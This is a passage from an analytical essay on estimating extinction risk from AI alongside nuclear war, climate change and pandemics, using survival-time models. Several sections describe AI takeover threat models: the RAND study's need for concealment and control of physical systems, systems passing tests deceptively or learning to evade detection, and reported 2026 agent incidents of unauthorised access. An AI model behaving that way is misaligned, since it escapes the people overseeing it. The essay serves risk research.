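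A team at RAND, an American research organisation, studied the physical side of this step. Its leader, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They did not ask whether an AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed, and they counted nothing short of the death of the whole species. They looked at three means:

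- **Nuclear weapons.** Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, the explosions, fallout and cooling would probably leave survivors. There are too few warheads to make all farmland unusable.
- **Pathogens.** The team thought this a plausible threat. But a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. An AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.
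- **Changes to the climate.** Ordinary warming would leave some habitable places, including near the poles. Much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, if an AI could arrange their production on a huge scale without being stopped.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the intent to do so, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer considers extinction immensely hard to bring about but possible, and thinks somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

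The study gives good reason to doubt that a large disaster would automatically kill everyone. But it gives no probability, and because it examined only three known threats, it can't rule out that an AI more capable than any human might find another way to kill everyone.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes a different objection, that an AI would have no reason to hurry if people permanently lost control. It could set one part of the population against another, or return to the survivors later. This weakens the argument that remote communities would survive, because remoteness protects people better against a single catastrophe than against an opponent that stays in charge for centuries. But the objection assumes that people never regain control and that the AI would eventually be hostile or indifferent to their survival.

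To account for this objection, a survival-time model would represent the missing step as a hazard rate that begins when people lose control. If that hazard were 1% a year, humans would be extinct in about 10% of such worlds after a decade and about 63% after a century. Disempowerment in 2060 would then add much less to the risk of extinction by 2100 than to the risk by 2200, so any estimate of the share of these worlds that end in extinction needs to specify a date.

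Sienicki and Sienicki describe a longer path by which a disaster could lead to extinction. A dangerous AI process has to cause real effects, the effects have to spread, attempts to stop them have to fail, civilisation has to suffer a catastrophe, and efforts to preserve or rebuild it have to fail. Even if everyone lost the ability to have children, this would not count as extinction until the last person had died, and medicine might restore that ability before then.

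Gradual disempowerment is another path in their analysis, and it may involve no disaster. Institutions hand over important decisions to AI, people lose the habit and the means of making them, and eventually they have no realistic way to take them back. Humanity could be prosperous at every stage. Evidence for this path is therefore weak evidence for extinction, and evidence of a dangerous pathogen would reveal little about gradual disempowerment.

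They warn against multiplying the same list of factors for every kind of AI risk. Blocking one path to extinction does not block the others. The factors also share causes, since the institutions that would stop a disaster might be the ones people need for recovery. If one collapse removed the means of both prevention and recovery, treating the two failures as independent would underestimate the total risk.

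### Which steps people can measure

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as claims that researchers can assess separately. Three of these are that AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use, that some will develop goals that conflict with human goals, and that they will seek power to achieve those goals. Researchers can look for early signs of all three in current systems, but they cannot yet do this for the later claims that power-seeking will lead to permanent disempowerment and that this will be an existential catastrophe.

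Capability tests record how often a system succeeds at a task in a contained environment, which gives some information about what it could do. They can cover persuasion and concealment, two of the abilities on RAND's list. Whether AI could keep itself running without people depends on robots, factories and power stations, which anyone can study without testing an AI. Its access to physical systems depends on which ones people choose to connect it to.

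None of these measurements gives the probability that an AI would attempt a dangerous task. If it succeeded at such a task in half of its tests, the risk would still depend on how often it attempted one outside them. Carlsmith adds that a system with long-term goals might behave well during testing so that people would release it. Failing a test is therefore stronger evidence of danger than passing is of safety, because a clever but unsafe system could also pass.

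Narrower harms are easier to quantify than extinction. For fraud or cyberattacks that use AI, modellers can estimate how many attempts people make, how many succeed and how much each costs, then check those estimates against later records. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. An indicator could help a government notice that a situation was getting worse. Converting it into a yearly probability of extinction would require knowing how the two are related, and there are no past human extinctions from which to estimate that.

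Sienicki and Sienicki run into the same difficulty when they describe a "capability–control gap", the capabilities of AI minus people's capacity to control it. The subtraction makes sense only if both quantities have the same units, and neither quantity has agreed units. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the gap as shorthand, and note that people might still have enough control even as the gap widens.

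### Near misses as evidence

Engineers often estimate the risk of a rare accident from smaller events that could have led to one. A safety analyst at a power station can learn from a failed pump even if the backup worked. This is precursor analysis, and it needs more than a list of alarming events:

Expected catastrophes per year = N × r × c

N is the number of opportunities a year for something to go wrong, r is the share of them that produce a precursor, and c is the probability that a precursor escalates into a catastrophe.

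Some recent AI incidents may be such precursors. In 2026, agents from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, accessed outside computer systems without authorisation. Carlsmith had listed breaking out of contained environments and gaining unauthorised access to resources among the "warning shots" that should worry people. These incidents show that agents can get past the limits people intended, which is one of the early steps in the chain. Not every such incident shows an AI seeking power, because an agent may also cross a boundary that somebody set up badly.

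Suppose developers ran 10 million agent tasks in a year and five produced an incident of this kind. The precursor rate would be one in 2 million tasks. If use grew tenfold and nothing else changed, they should expect 50 incidents the next year. Without the number of tasks, nobody could tell whether a rise from five to 50 meant that agents had become more dangerous or were only being used more. Developers could get this number from their own records, if they agreed on what counts as an opportunity and published comparable figures.

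The escalation probability is harder to estimate. With five incidents a year, the yearly risk of a catastrophe would be 0.5% if one incident in 1,000 led to one, and 0.0005% if one in a million did. Five incidents without a catastrophe are too few to show which rate is right. Even if the escalation probability were 45%, there would be a 5% chance that none of the five escalated.

Data on more incidents would improve the estimate only if those incidents resembled the ones that could lead to extinction. People can shut down a weak system that does something forbidden, but they may be unable to remove a much more capable one that has spread widely. The probability that an incident escalates could therefore rise as AI improves, and a low value measured today would not apply to AI that surpasses human ability.

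The count of precursors could also mislead in the opposite direction. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at predicting which actions people will detect. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can catch. A fall in incidents might therefore mean that systems had become safer or just better at avoiding detection, and these explanations would call for opposite changes to the survival curve. He adds that a system might learn to avoid detection around when it learns why power is useful, leaving few warnings to count.

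Warnings can also lower the risk by prompting people to act, but Carlsmith doubts that they will be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about the danger of climate change by the 1980s, yet the problem kept growing. Some AI developers might go ahead because they think the risk is smaller than others do, or because they are more willing to take it.

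When engineers cannot observe escalation directly, they ask which safeguards were still in place after a near miss and how often each fails. A power station has maintenance records for its pumps and valves, and AI developers could build similar records for the monitoring that detects an agent's misbehaviour and the controls that stop it. No such record exists for the last safeguard, which is people's ability to take back control from systems more capable than they are. This is Carlsmith's fifth step, and he put its failure rate at 40%, while the superforecasters put it at 5%.

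## Whether nuclear, climate and pandemic risks are better measured

AI is not the only threat without a record for its last step. No nuclear war, change in climate or pandemic has ever killed everyone, so nobody has been able to count how often one would. Yet the 2022 simulation gave all three threats a survival time or something like one, and gave AI only a date. To judge whether that was fair, it helps to split each risk in two:

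Probability of extinction = probability of the initiating event × probability that the event ends in extinction

Baum made a similar separation in a 2020 paper, which he summarised for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He argues that researchers have to study both how likely an event is and how severe it could be, whatever severity threshold they choose. Published figures for nuclear war or pandemics often cover only likelihood.

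### How researchers got their numbers

Baum was replying to *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), which reviewed 66 sources on threats to humanity. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a specific model, data set or analytical argument. Only a handful of these roughly 30 sources were about AI, so most of the opinion-based figures concerned other threats.

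Beard and colleagues also gave each method informal ratings, some of which appear here:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Examples of threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | Nuclear war, pandemics |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Nuclear war, AI |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Climate change, pandemics |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | Nuclear war, climate change |
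| Surveys that average opinions | Medium | Low | AI, nuclear war |
| Structured questioning of experts | Medium to high | Medium | Pandemics, nuclear war |

The surveys behind most AI figures are, by these ratings, more rigorous than the extrapolations some researchers have used for nuclear war. However, a method's rating doesn't show how much of the problem the method covers. A climate model may deserve a high rating for predicting temperatures, but a model of extinction must also account for what people would do at those temperatures.

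Baum noticed that the methods rated highest for quality were also the hardest to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accept this in *Existential Risk Assessment*, but argue that the field could easily improve both quality and ease of use. Their review had already suggested training researchers to judge their own uncertainty. Most people can learn to do this reliably in a few hours, but few of the researchers who offered personal estimates reported having had any training. Baum also doubts that a number is always necessary, since an action that reduces a risk without any downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. That is sensible advice for a government, but a survival-time model still needs a numerical estimate of the risk.

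### Nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, a record of about 81 years. If the yearly probability of nuclear war had been a constant 2.8%, there would have been a 10% chance of a record this long. At 1% a year the chance would have been 44%, and at 0.01% it would have been 99%. The record is evidence against a yearly probability much above 3%, but it is little help in choosing among lower figures. The danger has also changed over time, as the number of warheads has fallen from over 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500.

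Near misses can add to a short record. Beard and colleagues give the example of an asteroid strike with a probability of 0.004 a year. A century has a 67% chance of passing without a strike, so an analyst who counted only strikes would probably underestimate the risk. Counting asteroids that passed close to Earth would give a better estimate. This works well for asteroids because simple geometry shows what share of close passes should end in a collision. Nobody has an equivalent rule for nuclear crises, so a list of false alarms and confrontations has the same weakness as a list of AI incidents.

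Some researchers have estimated the missing probability by dividing a crisis into steps. Martin Hellman multiplied the probabilities of four events that could turn a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis into a nuclear war. According to Beard and colleagues, he openly selected his evidence so as not to appear alarmist. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler studied accidental war between the United States and Russia using a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it. Baum and two colleagues later extended the tree to all the important scenarios for war between nuclear states, but did not calculate an overall probability.

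The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for cases without statistics of past experience. In a comment collected in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, a forecaster of nuclear risk calls nuclear war "pretty close to a definitional example" of such uncertainty. The forecaster thinks breaking the problem into pieces makes it easier, and people give the same reason for dividing AI risk into steps.

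Researchers know more about what would happen after a war began, but they disagree about nuclear winter. *Extinction of the human species* describes the dispute. Xia and colleagues estimate that smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests. Over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, by their estimate, and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues expect milder effects because they think the fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely. Better fire and climate models could narrow this disagreement, but they would not settle the probability of extinction, because even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive.

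### Climate change

Climate change is already under way, and the question is how far temperatures will rise. This depends on emissions and on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) puts the likely range of climate sensitivity at 2.5 to 4°C. In IPCC reports, "likely" means a chance of at least two in three, so there may be up to a one in three chance that the true value is outside this range. No comparable physical estimate exists for AI.

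Climate physics is least certain at the temperatures that matter most for extinction. *Extinction of the human species* cites a model in which a common type of low cloud breaks up when carbon dioxide reaches 1,300 parts per million, about three times today's level, adding 8°C to the warming that has occurred by then. The IPCC's sensitivity range implies about 5.5 to 9°C of warming at that concentration, so the total could exceed 13°C. The cloud modelers stress that their result is very uncertain. Beard and colleagues note that most climate models, including the IPCC's, were not designed to study catastrophes. When one produces an extreme result, scientists disagree about whether it is a warning or a failure of the model.

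Evidence about how societies would cope is much thinner. Toby Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have left the worst cases "dangerously unexplored", and that climate change could make other threats worse. Both views can be right, because a risk that few people have studied may still be low, but confidence that it is low should be limited. Beard and colleagues describe one researcher who presented considerable evidence about climate change and then gave his own view of the danger, without using a specific method to derive that view from the evidence.

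### Pandemics

Of the three risks, natural pandemics have the best historical record. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and Covid-19 killed about 0.1% in 2021. Diseases that European colonists carried to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population. Researchers can use such events to estimate how often a pandemic reaches a given death toll, but they have to extrapolate far beyond them to estimate the chance that one kills everyone. *Extinction of the human species* says its author knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of human extinction.

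No comparable record exists for engineered pathogens. Beard and colleagues discuss estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza will start a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby used a simple model that multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes control. Fouchier used the same model, but his result differs from theirs by a factor of more than ten million.

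Questioning experts is difficult here too. When David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, many disputed that it could happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason it was impossible, then had them describe what such a disease would have to be like. Only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always be good enough. The experts did not want to be quoted because they thought even discussing such events could damage their reputations.

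### A yearly peril rate from forecasts

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, shows how to turn forecasts about engineered pathogens into a yearly risk. Clancy wanted to know whether faster science would do more harm than good if it also helped small groups create deadly viruses sooner. He assumes that at some date, the danger jumps to a higher level and stays there. His peril rate is the resulting increase in the yearly probability that any given person dies in an engineered pandemic. He calculates it from the 2022 tournament in four steps, shown here with the biosecurity experts' median forecasts:

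1. Take the probability that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. The experts gave 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100.
2. Adjust for the chance that AI transforms the world, or something else causes extinction, before such a pandemic can happen. This raises the forecasts to 1.26%, 9.06% and 14.62%.
3. Convert them to yearly rates and choose a date for the jump. The chance of a pandemic rises from 0.18% a year to a little over 0.5% in 2037.
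4. Multiply by the share of people who would die. Clancy assumes an average of 2% for pandemics that kill up to 10% of people, 20% for larger ones that leave survivors, and 100% for extinction.

The peril rate is 0.0385% a year based on the experts' forecasts and 0.0021% based on the superforecasters'. Clancy compares the first rate to an extra pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 in 2021 every two and a half years, and the second to one every 48 years.

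A survival-time model of extinction shouldn't use the peril rate itself, because it includes deaths in pandemics that most people survive. Clancy also estimates the yearly risk of extinction after the jump as 1 in 4,375 using the experts' forecasts and 1 in 625,000 using the superforecasters', which is about 140 times lower. On the experts' forecasts, extinction accounts for more than half of the peril rate, so even this measure of ordinary mortality depends mostly on an event for which there is no historical record.

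Clancy's adjustment for AI is probably too large. The experts' forecasts imply a 30% chance that, by 2100, either AI transforms the world or something other than an engineered pathogen causes extinction. Clancy assumes that engineered pandemics never happen in those futures, even if AI arrives in 2090, after decades in which one could have occurred. If we treat engineered pandemics and these other events as competing risks with constant hazards, the experts' 10.25% rises to about 12% instead of 14.62%.

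The method makes every assumption visible, but it cannot improve the forecasts it uses. Only 14 biosecurity experts contributed forecasts, and Clancy regards their forecasts as weak evidence that the danger will rise at all.

### From catastrophe to extinction

The tournament's forecasts for 2100 give a rough idea of how likely people thought it was that a catastrophe from each threat would end in extinction. The final column divides the median forecast for extinction by the median for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people. The pathogen forecasts come from a survey after the tournament, and the experts for each threat are specialists in it.

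| Threat | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Engineered pathogens | Experts | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| Natural pathogens | Experts | 1.5% | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

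Dividing one median by another may not give any real person's view, but some of the differences are too large to ignore. The experts thought engineered pathogens were less than three times as likely as natural ones to cause a catastrophe, but 100 times as likely to cause extinction. Nearly all of that difference comes from the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction. The two groups also disagreed about this chance much more for engineered pathogens (25% and 1.2%) than for AI (25% and 18%).

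Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over a century, much closer to his 1 in 10 for AI than to his 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war.

Luisa Rodriguez studied the last step in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within about a generation. She thinks extinction would be very unlikely even if 90% of people died in a disaster that also caused a nuclear winter. She expects millions of the 800 million survivors to starve, but her best guess is that between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions could live on stored food while they learned to fish or grow crops in the cold. With only 800,000 survivors, she still thinks extinction fairly unlikely. Her best guess is that it becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

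Part of her argument is a simple calculation. Suppose that 8 million people survive in separate groups, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out:

| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 92% |

Rodriguez finds it implausible that a group of 100,000 or more would have a 99% chance of dying out. She acknowledges that the calculation assumes the groups' fates are independent. If there were a 5% chance of something that killed every group, such as a disease that persisted everywhere, the risk in the first row would be at least 5% instead of 1 in 3,000. The historical evidence on how well survivors would manage is mixed. People lived without modern technology for thousands of years, but well-equipped European explorers often starved in places where local people thrived.

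Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe a general problem with very low estimates. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a model puts the chance that a nuclear war causes extinction at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the true figure is 1%. The overall probability is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated one. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong, which somebody has to judge.

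The quality of the evidence therefore depends more on the step than on the threat:

| Threat | Initiating event | Direct effects | Step to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 81-year record and near misses | Physical models, with a dispute over soot | Judgement |
| Climate change | Measured warming and physical models | Good evidence for moderate warming, little for extreme warming | Judgement |
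| Natural pandemics | Long record of outbreaks | Recorded death tolls | Judgement, supported by humanity's long survival |
| Engineered pandemics | Forecasts and disputed accident models | Partial evidence from natural diseases | Judgement |
| AI surpassing human ability | Forecasts and trends in test results | No tested model | Judgement |

Nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics are better measured than AI, except for the last step from catastrophe to the end of civilisation. Data on these risks can justify a number for the initiating event, and sometimes for a death toll. The 2022 simulation goes further than that evidence allows when it gives nuclear war and climate change a time until the end of civilisation but treats AI as too abstract for one. Engineered pandemics are measured about as poorly as AI, and less well than influenza, so a modeller who accepts forecasts for either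 engineered pandemics or AI has little reason to reject them for the other.

### Counting the same extinction twice

Once modellers have a hazard for each threat, they usually combine them. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) does this by multiplying the fractions of civilisations that survive each threat, which assumes that the threats are independent. Before looking at any evidence, it treats every fraction from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the average chance of survival is one half for one threat, a quarter for two and an eighth for three. Splitting "pandemics" into natural and engineered ones, and giving each the same starting assumption, would therefore halve humanity's estimated chance of survival even though the actual risks had not changed.

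AI makes the threats especially hard to separate. According to *Extinction of the human species*, AI could contribute to wars, speed up dangerous work in fields such as biology, or escape human control. Estimates of the risk from nuclear war or engineered pandemics could also include those wars and that biological work, as well as a loss of control in which an AI system used a pathogen.

For example, suppose the true extinction hazards, in chances per 100,000 a year, are:

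- 10 for pandemics that do not involve AI;
- 20 for pandemics that someone engineers with AI's help;
- 5 for wars that do not involve AI;
- 5 for wars that an AI system triggers;
- 30 for loss of control over AI without a war or pandemic.

The correct total is 70. What a modeller gets depends on where the 25 from the mixed cases go:

| Rule for the mixed cases | Pandemics | War | AI | Total | Chance of surviving 100 years |
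|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them under pandemics or war | 30 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 93.2% |
| Count them under AI | 10 | 5 | 55 | 70 | 93.2% |
| Count them under both | 30 | 10 | 55 | 95 | 90.9% |
| Count them under neither | 10 | 5 | 30 | 45 | 95.6% |

Either of the first two rules gives the right survival curve, although AI's share of the danger is 43% under one and 79% under the other. It is easy to apply the third rule by mistake. A modeller who takes a pandemic estimate from biologists and an AI estimate from computer scientists will count an AI-designed plague twice if both groups included it. The fourth result can occur if each group leaves the plague out because it assumes the other has covered it.

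None of these rules measures how much danger AI adds, because AI might also reduce other risks, for example by helping people develop vaccines faster. Suppose that without AI, the hazards from pandemics and war would have been 20 and 10 instead of 10 and 5. The total without AI would be 30, so AI adds 40, even though it is involved in 55. Deleting the AI column would give the wrong answer under either correct rule, leaving 40 under the first and 15 under the second instead of 30.

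Adding separate hazards can also miss extinctions that require two disasters. *Extinction of the human species* suggests that pathogens may be most likely to cause extinction in combination with other factors, and that a nuclear war would leave people much less able to deal with other threats. Suppose nuclear war and an engineered pandemic each have a 10% chance of happening this century, and only the two together would kill everyone. Studied separately, neither would appear to cause extinction. If the two were independent, the risk of extinction would be 1%. If war raised the chance of a pandemic to 50%, because governments released biological weapons or laboratories lost control of their samples, the risk would be 5%.

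Beard and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for problems like this. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events, each with a table of probabilities that depend on what else has happened. A modeller could give a pandemic one probability in peacetime, another during a war and a third if AI had made pathogens easier to design. Each extinction would count only once. In 2020 Beard and colleagues knew of nobody who had applied the method directly to existential risk. A network also needs more numbers than simple addition, and most of them would have to come from judgement.

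## Leaving AI out, giving a range or giving one figure

A modeller who doesn't trust these judgements can leave AI out, choose one figure anyway, or give a range. Leaving AI out sets its hazard to zero in the competing-risks sum, although this looks like the most cautious choice because it avoids publishing a number that nobody can defend.

Suppose all the other threats together have a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, and AI's hazard is constant and independent of theirs:

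| AI's hazard per year | Chance of surviving 100 years | Mean survival time |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90.5% | 1,000 years |
| Exactly zero | 90.5% | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 89.6% | 909 years |
| 0.1% | 81.9% | 500 years |
| 1% | 33.3% | 91 years |

The first two rows are identical. A modeller who is certain that AI is harmless would publish the same survival curve as one who thinks it may be deadly but can't say how deadly, even if the second warns in the text that AI is too abstract to measure.

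Leaving AI out can have a large effect on the estimated survival time even when the risk is small. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% and the risk from AI at 0.38%. If we treat these as constant hazards, leaving AI out raises the mean survival time from about 7,800 years to about 12,500.

A modeller can honestly leave AI out by stating that the curve shows the chance that nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids do not end humanity, assuming AI has no effect. That quantity is clear, and someone planning nuclear policy might want it. But it isn't even an upper limit on humanity's overall chance of survival, because AI might reduce these other dangers.

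### Adding AI with a default value

A modeller can also go wrong by adding AI to the list and letting a rule for ignorance supply the number. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin use such a rule in *Universal Doomsday*, where each threat starts with an average survival chance of one half. The chance of surviving N independent threats is then:

1 / 2^N

The chance of long-term survival is 1 in 16, or about 6%, when the listed threats are nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids. Adding AI halves it to about 3%. Adding solar storms instead would also halve it, because the calculation uses no information about a new threat except that it is on the list. Leaving AI out assumes that every civilisation survives it, while adding it assumes that on average half do, and neither assumption comes from evidence about AI.

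The paper's main argument makes the result even more sensitive to the number of threats listed. If many civilisations survived and spread through their galaxies, nearly everyone who ever lived would belong to one of them. We live in a young civilisation that has not done this, which is more likely if long-lived civilisations are rare. If a long-lived civilisation contains a million times as many people as a short-lived one, the chance of long-term survival falls from 50% to about 7% with one threat, and from 25% to about 1% with two. Adding a second threat therefore divides the chance of survival by about seven, instead of halving it.

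Some philosophers dispute this step. They think we should reason as if we were picked at random from everyone who might have existed, which cancels the argument completely. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin disagree with each other about whether this reasoning is right.

They also consider threats that nobody has thought of yet, just as nobody had imagined nuclear weapons before the 1930s. They assume that half of civilisations survive each threat, and try two probability distributions for the number of threats. By their formulas, both distributions give about a 40% chance of long-term survival. If long-lived civilisations have a billion times as many people, taking into account that we live in a young civilisation lowers this chance to about 2% with one distribution and about 4 in a million with the other. The distributions differ mainly in how quickly very large numbers of threats become unlikely,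 and nobody has data on that.

### One set of forecasts, many single figures

Replacing the default with expert forecasts does not settle the matter for long periods. In 2026, Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez calculated the probability that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, using three kinds of model:

- a temporary time of perils;
- a chain of conditions between which civilisation moves at random, with competing routes to collapse;
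- a causal model, in which the hazard depends on how capabilities and governance develop.

The analysis used the tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100 and took its natural background risk from the bound by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. The median probability of collapse still ranged from about 1% to about 49%, depending almost entirely on the model's structure. This spread was wider than the uncertainty within any single model, so a modeller who used only one structure and reported its margin of error would greatly understate the uncertainty.

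The forecasts leave this much freedom because they stop at 2100, less than a tenth of the way through the 1,000-year period. The AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100. The risk over the full period is still 3% if the danger ends that year, but 32% if the same yearly hazard continues.

The forecasts also concern extinction, while the models predict collapse. Sepulveda-Jimenez connects the two with a parameter, κ, and finds that the forecasts barely changed its value from the initial assumption. This could happen because a 1% forecast for extinction fits both a 2% chance of collapse, if half of collapses end in extinction, and a 10% chance, if a tenth do. More forecasts of extinction would not show which is right. Past collapses offer limited help because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a collapse can last a long time and still be recoverable.

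The study is weak evidence because there is no sign of a journal version or peer review, and its abstract, which appears on an aggregator of research papers, doesn't give enough detail to check the calculations. The 1% is also labelled "post-alignment", which suggests that it describes a future in which people have already made AI safe. If so, the 1% and 49% differ partly because they describe different futures. But the general point does not depend on these figures, because the 3% and 32% above differ by a factor of ten with no change to the forecast.

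Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that any single figure for long-term existential risk mainly reflects the structure its modeller chose. The LessWrong post *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes a similar argument, although it accepts Bayesian reasoning and generally favours putting numbers on uncertainty. Two people who disagree about whether a coin is fair will come to agree after enough tosses, almost regardless of their initial beliefs. Extinction cannot be observed repeatedly in this way, so people's estimates of its probability continue to depend on what they believed at first.

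### What a range means

An interval probability is a range given instead of a single figure because the evidence does not determine one. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator who puts the chance that an AI model produces inaccurate information between 25% and 50%, instead of at 40%. The evaluator thinks this outcome is at least as likely as getting two heads in a row with a fair coin, and no more likely than getting heads on a single toss.

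They also recommend grading the strength of the underlying knowledge. Because the grade describes the evidence rather than the quality of the analysis, a transparent and methodical estimate of extinction risk from AI could still deserve the lowest grade.

A single probability can hide how much its author knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. One third might be a reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling a star, since one of the three visible sides has one. But only one side in six definitely has a star, and as many as four in six could. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, which measures the evidence for an outcome, and the higher figure Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it.

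He applies this to two experts who both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25%:

| | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Expert B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Experts A and B both arrive at 25% because a quarter of the evidence they have points to catastrophe. Expert A claims to know the odds well, while Expert B knows almost nothing about them. A government might see more need to pay for research after hearing from Expert B than after hearing from Expert A.

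Lohn's method still requires judgement, because somebody has to decide how much evidence supports each side. He also warns that when contradictory expert opinions are combined, Belief and Plausibility can stop being lower and upper limits on a probability. A modeller who wants a range of survival curves should therefore ask directly for the lowest and highest hazards that the evidence allows.

Suppose the extinction risk from AI is between 0.01% and 1% a year. Humanity's chance of surviving AI is then between 37% and 99% over 100 years, and between nearly zero and 90% over 1,000 years. The modeller can draw both survival curves and shade the area between them. But the shading doesn't show which curves are more likely, and readers may wrongly assume the truth is probably near the middle.

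### Averaging over hazards

A modeller who is willing to say how likely each hazard is can calculate a single survival curve by averaging the survival probabilities. Averaging the hazards first gives a different, incorrect answer.

Suppose a modeller thinks hazards of 1% and 0.01% a year are equally likely to be correct. The chance of surviving t years is:

S(t) = ½e^(−0.01t) + ½e^(−0.0001t)

The average of the two hazards is 0.505% a year. The last column shows what happens if the modeller uses it as though it were the true hazard:

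| Years | Survival at 1% a year | Survival at 0.01% a year | Average of the two curves | Survival at the average hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.5% | 99.9% | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| 100 | 36.8% | 99.0% | 67.9% | 60.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 90.5% | 45% | 0.6% |

The two methods give almost the same chance of survival over ten years. Over 1,000 years, the correct method gives humanity a 45% chance of survival, while using the average hazard gives 0.6%. Using the average hazard assumes with certainty that the world is moderately dangerous, and humanity would be very unlikely to survive 1,000 years in such a world. But the modeller believes there is a 50% chance that the world is fairly safe, in which case humanity would probably survive that long. The mean survival time is 5,050 years by the correct method and 198 years using the average hazard.

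The hazard implied by the averaged curve starts at 0.505% a year and falls over time, even though each possible hazard is constant. After 100 years of survival, the low hazard has become more likely, because a humanity facing the high one would probably have died out. The chance that the high hazard is correct is then 27%, which gives an overall hazard of 0.28% a year. After 1,000 years, the overall hazard is close to 0.01% a year.

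This looks much like a real decline in danger, and the curve alone may not distinguish the two. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) finds the same difficulty in data on how often AI agents complete tasks of different lengths. The success rates can suggest that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task, but they could also come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard. Researchers can learn more by having the agent repeat the same task. Nobody can repeat human history, so a long period without extinction would not show whether the world had become safer or had always been fairly safe.

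Averaging still requires judgement because the result depends heavily on the weights. If the modeller gave the 1% hazard a weight of 10% instead of 50%, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would rise from 45% to 81%. Showing the separate curves and the weights along with the average would therefore help readers.

### How much spending a risk would justify

Governments have to make decisions about AI before anyone settles these questions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) summarises the science for them. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report describes experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI as varying widely.

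"Vary widely" is a fair description of the disagreement, but it could mean a range from 1% to 5% or from 0.001% to 50%. A government needs to know whether the difference would change what it should do. One way to find out is to calculate the break-even risk, the probability above which a policy is worth its cost.

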